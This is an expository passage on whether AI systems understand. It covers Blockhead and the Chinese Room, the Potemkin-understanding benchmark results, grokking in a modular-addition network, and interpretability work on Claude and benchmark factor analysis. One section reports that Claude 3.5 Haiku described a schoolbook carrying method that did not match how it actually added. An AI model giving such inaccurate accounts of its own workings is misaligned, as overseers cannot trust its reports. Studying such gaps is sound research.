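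Like LOOK-UP, the table of falling objects, Blockhead only looks up its answers. Asking LOOK-UP about a time missing from its table would reveal this. Blockhead can't be tested with new cases, because it has a sensible reply stored for everything the judge could type within the permitted length.

Such a table would be enormous. Suppose that a conversation has 1,000 characters, counting both sides, which is about a minute of speech, and that each is one of 30 on the keyboard (26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks). There are 30 possibilities for the first character, 30 × 30 for the first two, and 30¹⁰⁰⁰ for all 1,000. Since 30 is about 10 to the power 1.477, 30¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10¹⁴⁷⁷.

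The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few to store every string of just 55 characters at one string per atom. Most strings are gibberish, and the programmers could leave out those in which the machine's side of the conversation is gibberish. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, which means that each new letter is on average about as hard to predict as a coin toss. On that estimate, there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, sensible conversations of 1,000 characters. The machine needs only one reply to each remark, but if the judge types half of the characters, the table must still cover more than 10¹⁵⁰ things that a sensible judge might type.

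### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block thought it didn't matter that the machine was impossible to build, and he was right when the argument is used against a definition. If someone defines a square as a figure with four equal sides, a rhombus refutes the definition even if nobody has ever drawn one. Similarly, anyone who defines understanding as giving sensible replies has to say that Blockhead would understand, which almost nobody wants to say.

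Most people who test machines need only a weaker claim, that sensible replies are good evidence of understanding. The size of the table supports this claim, because nobody could store it, so a real machine that gets through a long and open conversation must be producing its replies from something far smaller. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes this kind of compression part of his account of understanding. He counts a pattern in some data as real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts the data considerably better than chance. On his account, a system understands something about a target if it has an internal model that captures such patterns, has a stable connection to the target and makes reliable predictions from the model. A system that only memorizes has captured no pattern, so by this definition it has no understanding.

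The calculation does not rule out passing a shorter test by looking up stored answers. A table of answers to the 10,000 most common exam questions would fit on a phone, and many of those questions may have appeared in a language model's training texts.

Someone could rescue the definition from the Blockhead counterexample by adding that the machine must be small enough to build. But they would have to explain why size matters to understanding, and the obvious explanation is that a small machine needs some internal structure to get the answers right. Understanding would then depend on that structure, as people with model-based accounts have always said.

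Blockhead also separates understanding from usefulness, test performance and the general factor. It could help someone change a tyre as well as a mechanic could, but it would have no reply beyond its 1,000 characters. It could do well on the verbal parts of an intelligence test. A group of Blockheads with different numbers of errors in their tables would even produce a general factor, because those with more errors would tend to do worse on every test.

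### What each argument rules out

Block argued only that behaviour is not sufficient for intelligence, so a program that worked out its replies in the right way might still be intelligent. Searle rejected that possibility. He considered a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, and imagined the man running it by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes. He thought that the man and the pipes still wouldn't understand Chinese, however closely the flow of water matched the activity in the brain.

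Someone with an ability-based account therefore has to resist both Searle's argument and Block's. Someone with a model-based account can accept Block's, because his lookup table lacks the structure they require, but must reject Searle's if a program can have that structure.

### Does understanding require experience?

In 1980 Searle was mainly concerned with meaning. He later tied meaning to consciousness, arguing in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that a mental state must be at least potentially conscious. On that view, a machine that could never have experiences could not understand anything. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may also explain some of the Chinese Room's appeal, because a Chinese speaker reading Chinese presumably has a quite different experience from the man matching shapes.

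The philosopher Galen Strawson compared two people listening to the news in French, one who speaks only French and one who speaks only English. They hear the same sounds, but only the French speaker has the experience of understanding them. Most people will recognize this difference from their own lives, which is good evidence that understanding usually feels like something to a person. But the listeners also differ in what they can do, since only the French speaker could tell you the news.

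Some philosophers think that a conscious act of imagination is essential to understanding, or at least to a deeper kind of it. Chen and colleagues use the example of the sun, which has 1,300,000 times the volume of the earth. A person who knows this figure can still learn something by seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. But the picture also lets that person answer new questions, such as how many earths would fit in a line across the sun. A machine can get the answer, about 109, by taking the cube root of 1,300,000, without picturing anything. The picture clearly helps people understand the sizes, but their understanding might still consist in being able to work out such answers.

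Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, distinguishes the feeling of understanding from understanding itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. It is not sufficient because bad explanations can produce it, as conspiracy theories often do. It also seems unnecessary, since an engineer who uses Newton's laws every day may understand them but no longer feel any flash of insight. Carl Hempel had earlier left understanding out of his theory of explanation because he thought of it largely as a sense of satisfaction that varies from person to person.

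Given De Regt's distinction, the lack of "aha!" moments is not a reason to think that machines cannot understand. The distinction does not refute the stronger claim that a being with no experiences at all understands nothing. That claim is difficult to test because there is no accepted way to measure experience. Its defenders mostly rely on examples of people who have both the experience and the abilities.

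Chen and colleagues mention the intermediate possibility that understanding love consists in having an accurate internal model of it, but that only someone who has felt love can form that model. This fits the examples better than either extreme does. Whether understanding requires experience would then depend on what is being understood, so a machine without experience might understand falling objects perfectly well but grief badly or not at all.

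### Partial understanding

Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He wrote that he understood stories in English well, in French less well and in German less well still. But he insisted that a computer has no understanding of a story at all, not even the partial understanding he had in German.

The man in the room could do slightly better than that. After some years he might notice that one symbol appears only at the end of questions, or that certain symbols never occur side by side. He would then understand a little about how Chinese sentences work, but still nothing about hamburgers. Freeborn thinks people often confuse these two kinds of understanding when they discuss language models. He would first ask whether a model understands human language, and then whether that gives it any understanding of the world people talk about. The two questions need different evidence. Searle's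 argument is mostly about the second, and it leaves room for some understanding of grammar.

A pure table has no understanding on Freeborn's account, but programmers could replace Blockhead's table gradually. Suppose they delete every conversation about addition and install a routine that adds. The table gets smaller, and the machine can now do sums that were too long for it before. They do the same for chess, then for train timetables, and eventually they have a program of ordinary size. No single replacement seems to turn a machine that understands nothing into one that understands everything it talks about. If the final program understands anything, it probably acquired that understanding piece by piece. Block's example describes only the first machine in this series. Searle would say that the last machine understands no more than the first, because both only manipulate symbols.

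### An exam made for people

Real language models fall somewhere between the table and the ideal program, and people often judge them by exams. Chen and colleagues mention a report that GPT-4, released in 2023, scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. A law student with that score probably understands the law. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask what would justify the same conclusion about a machine.

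An exam covers only a tiny share of the possible questions about a subject. Mancoridis and colleagues think this is enough to test people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people only ever make one of two mistakes about it, thinking either that the pattern is 5-8-5 or that any three-line poem will do. A teacher can then detect both mistakes by asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, because only a student with the right idea will say no.

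They call such a question, or the smallest set of questions that serves the same purpose, a keystone. More formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on everything in S agrees with it everywhere.

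Now suppose a machine correctly rejects the 5-8-5 poem but also rejects every haiku about trains. No person makes this mistake, so the teacher didn't test for it, and the machine passes the exam without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great.

They conclude that an exam made for people is a valid test of a machine's understanding if the machine can misunderstand in the same ways people can. Strictly, the machine doesn't have to make every mistake people make, as long as it makes no others. If it makes others, its score still predicts how it will do on similar exam questions, but not on different tasks.

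The Force Concept Inventory relies on people making mistakes in this limited way, since its wrong answers match common misconceptions. A machine with different misconceptions might not choose those answers.

### Defining a concept and using it

To look for mistakes of this kind, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each one and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could identify whether an example was an instance of the concept, write an instance that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

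In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then had to complete a poem with a word that rhymes with "out", and chose "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said that they do not.

The models got these shares of the tasks wrong:

| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
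| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The published classification rates are twice those given here. A model that guesses will get half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, and Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rates so that guessing would score 1. The conference version of their paper gives an overall classification rate of 0.44 before halving, while the other version gives 0.55, which is the average of the seven models' rates.

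The averages hide large differences between subjects. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9% of the examples from game theory but 41% of those about psychological biases. Gemini and Qwen2-VL failed every writing task in game theory, while Claude made no mistakes in writing or editing examples of biases. All of these models could reliably define the sunk cost fallacy, but they couldn't reliably judge whether a friend's letter showed it.

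Mancoridis and colleagues also considered whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or no consistent idea. They had nine models produce examples and non-examples and then, in a separate conversation, classify their own answers. GPT-4o's classifications contradicted its earlier answers 32% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's about 31%. This is good evidence that those two had no stable interpretation of many concepts. But the rate was only 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and even lower for OpenAI's o3-mini, both of which are reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek-R1 still got half of the editing tasks wrong, so inconsistency can't explain most of its mistakes.

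A second test needed no human judges. When a model correctly answered a question from a standard exam set, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. To catch models that mark every answer correct, it also had to write slightly wrong answers and grade those. Across nine models, the grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

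Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model that misunderstands a concept may also approve its own wrong answers. The test does miss those errors, but it may also count errors that have nothing to do with the concept. A model that understands second cousins could still lose track of whose grandfather is whose. And if a model is asked to write a wrong answer but writes a correct one by mistake, it will seem to grade incorrectly when it later marks that answer correct.

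### How much the test can show

The main criticism of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* concerns its assumption about people. The paper treats a correct definition as a keystone, assuming that anyone who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students memorize definitions all the time without being able to apply them. The case of the physics students supports this objection, since some graduate students could state Archimedes' principle without knowing why it is true.

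Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated their analysis with stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and found that models which passed were only modestly better at further questions. They also published examples of mistakes that they thought no person who understood the concept would make. But they did not give the tasks to people. Without a human error rate, it is hard to tell whether the models fail in ways that people don't or resemble Ana, the student who could recite Newton's laws but not use them. The general argument about exams would hold in either case, but if the models are like Ana, the problem is that definitions were used as the exam.

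The LessWrong post also objects that doubling the rates makes the models look worse. This is fair for the classification rates, but the post also halves the writing and editing rates, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled, so it makes the models look better than they were.

Some of the tasks may have measured something other than understanding. In the tasks on biases, the models classified posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the right answer was the one chosen by most of three psychologists. People can reasonably disagree about whether an unhappy boyfriend is showing naive cynicism. In game theory, some writing tasks required a grid of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of solutions of a certain kind. An economist who understood the concept might fail at this without pencil and paper. Rhymes and syllables pose a different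 difficulty because language models receive text in chunks that do not correspond to sounds. A model may therefore fail a task for reasons unrelated to the concept, like the apes that did worse with a tool than with a finger.

The seven models tested all date from 2024 or early 2025. Models from 2026 do far better on many other tests, so their error rates on this one could be much lower, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with them.

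Researchers still find similar gaps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognize what a character in a story knows with how well they use this to predict and judge the character's behaviour. For example, a model might recognize that a shopper cannot know that the crisps in a sealed tube are mouldy, yet predict that she will complain instead of paying. On one set of stories, a Llama model answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states correctly but only 27.5% of those about behaviour. On a second set, the gap between recognizing and applying never exceeded 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model was better at applying than at recognizing. The researchers also recovered part of the lost accuracy by intervening, which suggests that the models had some of the ability they failed to use.

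## A network that learns addition: degrees of understanding seen from inside

Exams show a system's answers, but Searle and Block were concerned with how the system produces them. Researchers can find this out for a small neural network by reading every number in it, removing parts of it and seeing how its answers change. One of the most thoroughly studied examples is a network that learned a simple kind of addition. It memorized answers at first and later learned to calculate them, so researchers could watch something like LOOK-UP turn into something like EQUATION.

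### From memorizing to calculating

The task was addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. If the ordinary sum is 113 or more, you subtract 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55.

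Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to reduce its errors. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on pairs it had not seen, and thousands more passes through the training pairs barely changed either score. Then, after about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

Researchers call this late jump grokking, after a word the novelist Robert Heinlein invented for deep understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

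The jump depends on weight decay, a penalty that pushes all the weights towards zero. A network that already gets every training pair right can still lower this penalty by producing the same answers with smaller weights. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks Nanda and colleagues trained never generalized. With enough training pairs, performance on seen and unseen pairs improved together, without a delay.

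### Adding on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. The method is easier to follow on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, we start with the angles 270° and 150°. Each angle marks a point on a circle of radius 1, and the point's two coordinates are the cosine and sine of the angle:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
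|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 270° | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 150° | −0.866 | 0.5 |

Two standard formulas give the coordinates of the sum, where *w* is the angle for one step:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 9 and 5, the cosine is 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866. These are the coordinates of 60°, or 2 o'clock, which is five hours after 9 o'clock. The method needs no separate step to subtract 12, because an angle that passes 360° starts again from zero.

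The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score for how close it is to the sum:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

On the clock, 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

With 113 numbers on the circle, each step is only about 3.2 degrees, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. The network avoids this by using five circles at once. On one of them each step is 14 times as large, about 45 degrees, and on the others it is 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. A wrong answer that scores well on one circle will score badly on others. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and its neighbours about −2.

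### What the scores hid

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its answers much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced its already tiny error by 70%, so the rest of the calculation had been slightly harmful.

They also made these removals at many points during training, which showed when the method developed:

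| Phase | Passes through the training pairs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | The network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Its answers to the training pairs came to depend on the five frequencies, but its scores hardly changed |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removed the memorized answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped |

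The general method was therefore mostly in place before the test scores began to improve. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorized answers acted as noise that masked the general method until it had grown comparably strong.

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode would disagree about those 8,000 passes in the middle. Dr Benchmark would look at the test scores and conclude that the network learned almost nothing and then suddenly understood, while Dr Decode would look at its internal structure and conclude that it understood a little more with each pass. Dr Benchmark could reasonably reply that a method that does not yet produce right answers is like Newton's law in the brain of someone who keeps misapplying it. But even Dr Benchmark has to accept that a sudden improvement in performance can have a gradual cause.

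### The same answers by different methods

Other networks also learn to add on circles. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same method in a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. Altering the weights confirmed that the network's accuracy depended on this method.

But a perfect score does not guarantee that a network uses this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. The number of circles also varies. Transformers used a handful of frequencies, while a simpler kind of network used about half as many as there are numbers, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113. The paper argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies these differences.

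On an ability-based account, two networks that get every pair right understand addition modulo 113 equally well. On a model-based account, whether they do depends on how closely we compare their structures. If both networks place numbers on circles but combine them differently, their structures match only in a loose sense. Similarly, one person may add 38 and 27 by carrying a digit and another by working out 40 + 25, and we would usually say that both understand addition.

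### Understanding as compression

The calculating network has replaced thousands of separate answers with one procedure, and some philosophers think that this kind of compression is central to understanding. Freeborn, who denies that a system which only memorizes has any understanding, measures it with the principle of minimum description length:

total length = length of the rule + length of whatever the rule leaves out

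Length is measured in bits, and one bit records one yes-or-no choice. A number between 0 and 112 takes about 6.8 bits to record, so a table of answers to the roughly 3,830 training pairs takes about 26,000 bits. A line of computer code that adds two numbers and finds the remainder might have 20 characters, or 160 bits, and it produces every answer in the table.

Suppose 38 of the answers in the table were misprints. We would then have to list these exceptions to the rule, using about 12 bits for the position of each misprint and 7 for its value. The total would rise to about 900 bits, still far below 26,000. If every answer were random, no rule would save any bits, and there would be nothing to understand.

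Freeborn thinks understanding increases as a system compresses more of the target's stable structure and keeps predicting correctly over a wider range of changes. His main example is planetary motion. Tycho Brahe could use his tables to estimate where Mars would be between two observations. Kepler could derive those positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of distance. Gauss explained why the force weakens in that way, using a field that spreads evenly in three-dimensional space.

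Compression is harder to measure inside a network. The addition network has about 226,000 weights both before and after the jump, far more than the 12,769 answers in a complete table. But weights that describe five waves can be specified more briefly than weights that store thousands of unrelated answers, because they follow a pattern. Nanda and colleagues found that the sum of the squared weights fell as the method formed, then sharply during cleanup. Beckmann and Queloz cite another study that estimated networks' description length and found that it usually decreases as they begin to generalize. Such figures are only estimates, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest description of something.

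The main objection to compression accounts is that the shortest description need not be the right one. If the training set had contained only pairs with an ordinary sum below 113, the rule "add the two numbers" would have fitted all of them. That rule is shorter than the correct one, but it gives the wrong answer for all the other pairs, which make up almost half of the total. Real networks make similar mistakes. A program that sorts photographs of animals may recognize cows by the grass they usually stand on. Ben, the physics student, also has a compact theory, based on impetus, that fits much of what he has seen.

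Freeborn accepts the objection and considers compression necessary for understanding but not sufficient. The pattern must also hold when irrelevant features change, so the animal program should still recognize a cow on a beach. But Freeborn admits that which features are irrelevant depends on our interests. Grass is irrelevant to whether an animal is a cow but relevant to what the cow eats. We therefore cannot judge from description length alone whether a system understands its target.

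### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz regard understanding as a grasp of connections. They sort the evidence from inside language models into three tiers by what the model connects.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which connects different appearances of the same thing. Each layer of a language model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in this space, called features, correspond to things or properties. For example, a point far along the "furriness" direction comes from text that strongly involves fur. A layer contains more features than neurons, so the features overlap. To separate them, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

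Researchers at Anthropic used this tool to find a Golden Gate Bridge feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and its strongest responses were all to that bridge rather than to other bridges or landmarks. To test whether the feature affected what the model wrote, the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, a technique called steering, and asked the model about its physical form. The model normally answered that it had none, but under steering it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

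Languages can also share features. When Anthropic asked a Claude model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time.

State-of-the-world understanding connects features to represent facts. For example, a strong weight from the Golden Gate Bridge feature to an "in San Francisco" feature lets a model recall where the bridge is. Facts can change, as in the board game Othello, where one move can flip many discs. Researchers trained a model on Othello games but left out every game that followed one particular opening, about a quarter of the possible games, and the model still predicted legal moves in them. Another team found that the model represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. When the researchers altered this record, the model predicted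 moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

Principled understanding connects many facts through the rule that produces them. It consists in having a circuit, which is a group of components that together carry out a general procedure. Beckmann and Queloz's clearest example is the addition network, which they think meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding.

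This claim is too generous. The network can correctly compute what the sum would have been if one of the numbers had been different. But it can't work out sums with a modulus of 100, since its circuit is fixed once training ends, and it has nothing like Chloe's ability to explain an answer or follow someone else's explanation. A pocket calculator also has a circuit that produces correct sums in general, and most people would be reluctant to say that it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network learned its procedure from examples, whereas engineers built the calculator's in. That difference is real, but relying on it makes understanding depend on how the circuit came about as well as on having it.

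The tiers also don't give each system a single rank, because which system understands more depends on what is being understood. The addition network reaches the highest tier for one small operation but has no concept of a bridge. Claude's bridge feature belongs to the lowest tier, though it connects with much else.

### Fractured understanding

Freeborn's own criteria do not depend on tiers. On his account, a system understands a property of a target to the extent that it meets four conditions, and the addition network meets all of them:

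- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target. The network has its circles.
- The model tracks the property without memorizing it. The network gets unseen pairs right.
- Fixed links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the model with the target. One symbol always stands for 55, and one output always stands for 13.
- The system can use the model to derive the property. The network calculates the answer itself.

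The last two conditions prevent a system from getting credit for someone else's work. If a researcher could decide afterwards which output stood for 13, almost any network could seem to add. Similarly, a researcher may be able to extract information that the network never uses. Freeborn therefore attributes understanding to the whole working system, including the fixed steps that encode questions and decode answers.

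He repeated the addition experiment with a slightly different transformer, trained on 60% of the pairs, and saw the same late jump. He considers it a clear case of a system moving from memorization to genuine understanding. The pocket calculator also seems to meet his conditions, but he intends them to describe a thin kind of understanding, not everything people mean by the word.

Scientific understanding, at its best, is more demanding. It is symbolic, so people can write it down and criticize it. It is also reductive, because it derives its results from something more basic, and unifying, because a few principles cover many cases, as Newton's laws cover both cannonballs and planets. Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that deep networks often understand real features of their targets but generally fall short of this ideal. Their internal variables do not match the natural variables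 of the subject, they do not explicitly derive results from more basic ones, and much of their ability consists of separate pieces that each work only locally.

He illustrates the difference with networks trained on some of Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned a curve for the planet's position in the sky over time. It could fill in positions between observations, but it contained nothing about the shape of the orbit. The other had an elliptical orbit built in and only had to find the ellipse's measurements. It estimated the eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle, at 0.096, close to the modern figure of 0.093. But it succeeded largely because Freeborn had supplied Kepler's assumptions, so the experiment shows what the first network's understanding lacked without showing that a network could discover it unaided.

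If Freeborn is right, we should expect the uneven performance that makes people disagree about these systems. A network may solve a difficult problem because one of its pieces fits that problem, then fail an easy one that none of its pieces covers. Neither result shows how well the network understands the subject as a whole.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku does ordinary addition in parts. In a 2025 report on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes research on how its models work internally, researchers traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One route estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses only the last digits and a memorized fact about 6 and 9 to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer the model gives.

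Neither route can add by itself, but together they give the correct sum as long as the first route's estimate is less than five away from it. If that estimate had been near 101, they would have given 105.

The researchers then asked the model how it got its answer. Its reply described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers found no sign that the model had used this method. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training texts, but learned to add through a separate process that it cannot report on.

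The model's explanation is a correct account of how to add 36 and 59, but a false account of what the model itself did. This mismatch doesn't show that the model fails to understand addition. Understanding how to do a task is different from understanding how one's own mind does it, and people are also better at the first. Freeborn points out that a physicist can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations, using an internal model she couldn't put into words. If we asked how she did it, she might well describe the equations. The mismatch does show that a model's explanation is poor evidence of how it reached its answer. In interviewing physics students, Swackhamer assumed that people's stated reasons are usually the ones they used.

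The component for 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. It became active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes are numbered from 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The model had evidently not learned a separate rule for journals. Its understanding of addition therefore has some of the unity that Freeborn thinks deep networks usually lack, even though separate components do different parts of the calculation.

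### Correlation and representation

Sceptics can object that none of these features represents anything. A system that predicts well will inevitably have internal states that correlate with what it predicts, so a state that is active whenever the Golden Gate Bridge comes up might still not be about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz describe a comparison with climate models. A suitable program could detect jet streams, the fast winds high in the atmosphere, in a climate model's calculations even if the model had no variable for them, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams.

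Beckmann and Queloz reply that a genuine representation must also play a causal role in how the system does its task. Interventions can test for this role. They are most convincing for the addition network, because removing the five frequencies destroys its ability to add, while keeping only those frequencies preserves it. The Othello results are also strong, since changing one disc in the model's record changes its moves as expected from the rules of the game.

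The evidence from large language models is weaker. Setting a feature to ten times its maximum puts the model in a state it would never normally reach. The Anthropic researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku also had to make quite large changes to get interesting effects, and they concluded that the features they had found were only part of the explanation. Sparse autoencoders can also pick up statistical artefacts. One study that Beckmann and Queloz cite applied them to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and still found features that seemed interpretable.

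Searle would reject the reply even if the evidence were perfect, because he would consider a feature just another symbol. The interventions can show that a system relies on an internal structure, but not whether that structure is enough for meaning.

### From small networks to large ones

Findings about a small network may not hold for a large one. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks doing one task. Even closely related tasks can be harder to analyse. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some other operations in modular arithmetic have no neat formula to look for, and finds that multiplication leaves a different kind of trace in the weights than addition does. Beckmann and Queloz call Othello a "fruit fly" experiment because the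 game has 64 squares and fixed rules, while the world is open-ended and unpredictable.

Some of the findings carry over to large language models. Beckmann and Queloz cite several studies in which these models do ordinary addition partly by working with remainders, for example using remainders after division by 2 to tell whether the sum is even. But a large model has many other mechanisms working at the same time. Beckmann and Queloz compare it to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

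This can stop a model from using what it understands. Researchers found a circuit in one model that correctly detected whether a conclusion followed from its premises, but other mechanisms that responded to plausibility often overrode it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than an equally valid one that all apples are fruits. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing and overriding their own shortcuts. Because the same right answer could come from a good circuit or a bad shortcut, they conclude that success on a wide range of questions doesn't justify trusting a model as we would trust a person who did as well.

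Like LOOK-UP and EQUATION, these networks give no information about g, but they do show that shortcuts are sometimes good enough for a particular goal. The Othello model seems to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules work when few moves remain. Similarly, the addition network got every training pair right both before and after it learned to calculate, so understanding addition would not have improved its answers if those were the only sums anyone needed.

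## A table of language-model scores: is there a general factor in AI?

A general factor describes differences among many test-takers, so it can't be found by testing a single network. Since 2023, researchers have looked for one by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. A table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark has the same form as the marks Spearman collected from schoolboys, so the same calculation works on it. The result is a general factor of model scores, which is different from g.

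### The first two studies

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two studies. Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models in 2023, and David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 in 2024. The models in the 2023 study had between 410 million and 530 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Scores on 34 tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and Burnell and colleagues summarized the scores with three factors, called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension.

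The name of the last of these factors, comprehension, doesn't show that it measures understanding, because researchers name a factor after seeing which tests load on it. Tests of summarizing texts and answering questions about them loaded on this one, but so did tests of recalling facts. The factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so "size" would have been almost as good a name. The three-factor model also fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to their small sample.

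Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed the redundant ones. They first tried to group the benchmarks into categories that psychologists use for human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the scores did not fit. The scores instead fit a model with one general factor, on which every benchmark loaded heavily, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The average loading on the general factor was 0.81, so that factor accounted for about 66% (0.81 squared) of the variance.

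### Nineteen models and five benchmarks

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models from seven organizations on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the table is empty, because the newer benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out, and developers have stopped reporting results on some of the older ones. Nineteen models had scores on all of these five:

- MMLU, which covers general knowledge
- GSM8K, which has arithmetic problems at primary-school level
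- MATH, which has problems from mathematics competitions
- HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs
- GPQA Diamond, which has science questions at doctoral level

The five eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, so the first factor accounts for 4.50 / 5, or 90%, of the differences among the models.

The eigenvalues also give an effective dimensionality, which estimates how many independent things the five benchmarks measure:

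effective dimensionality = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares)

If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 and the result would be 25 / 5 = 5. If they all ranked the models identically and in the same proportions, the first eigenvalue would be 5, the rest would be 0, and the result would be 25 / 25 = 1. For the 19 models it is

5² / (4.50² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.03²) = 25 / 20.4 ≈ 1.2

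The five benchmarks therefore told Krakauer only a little more about how these models differ than a single one would have.

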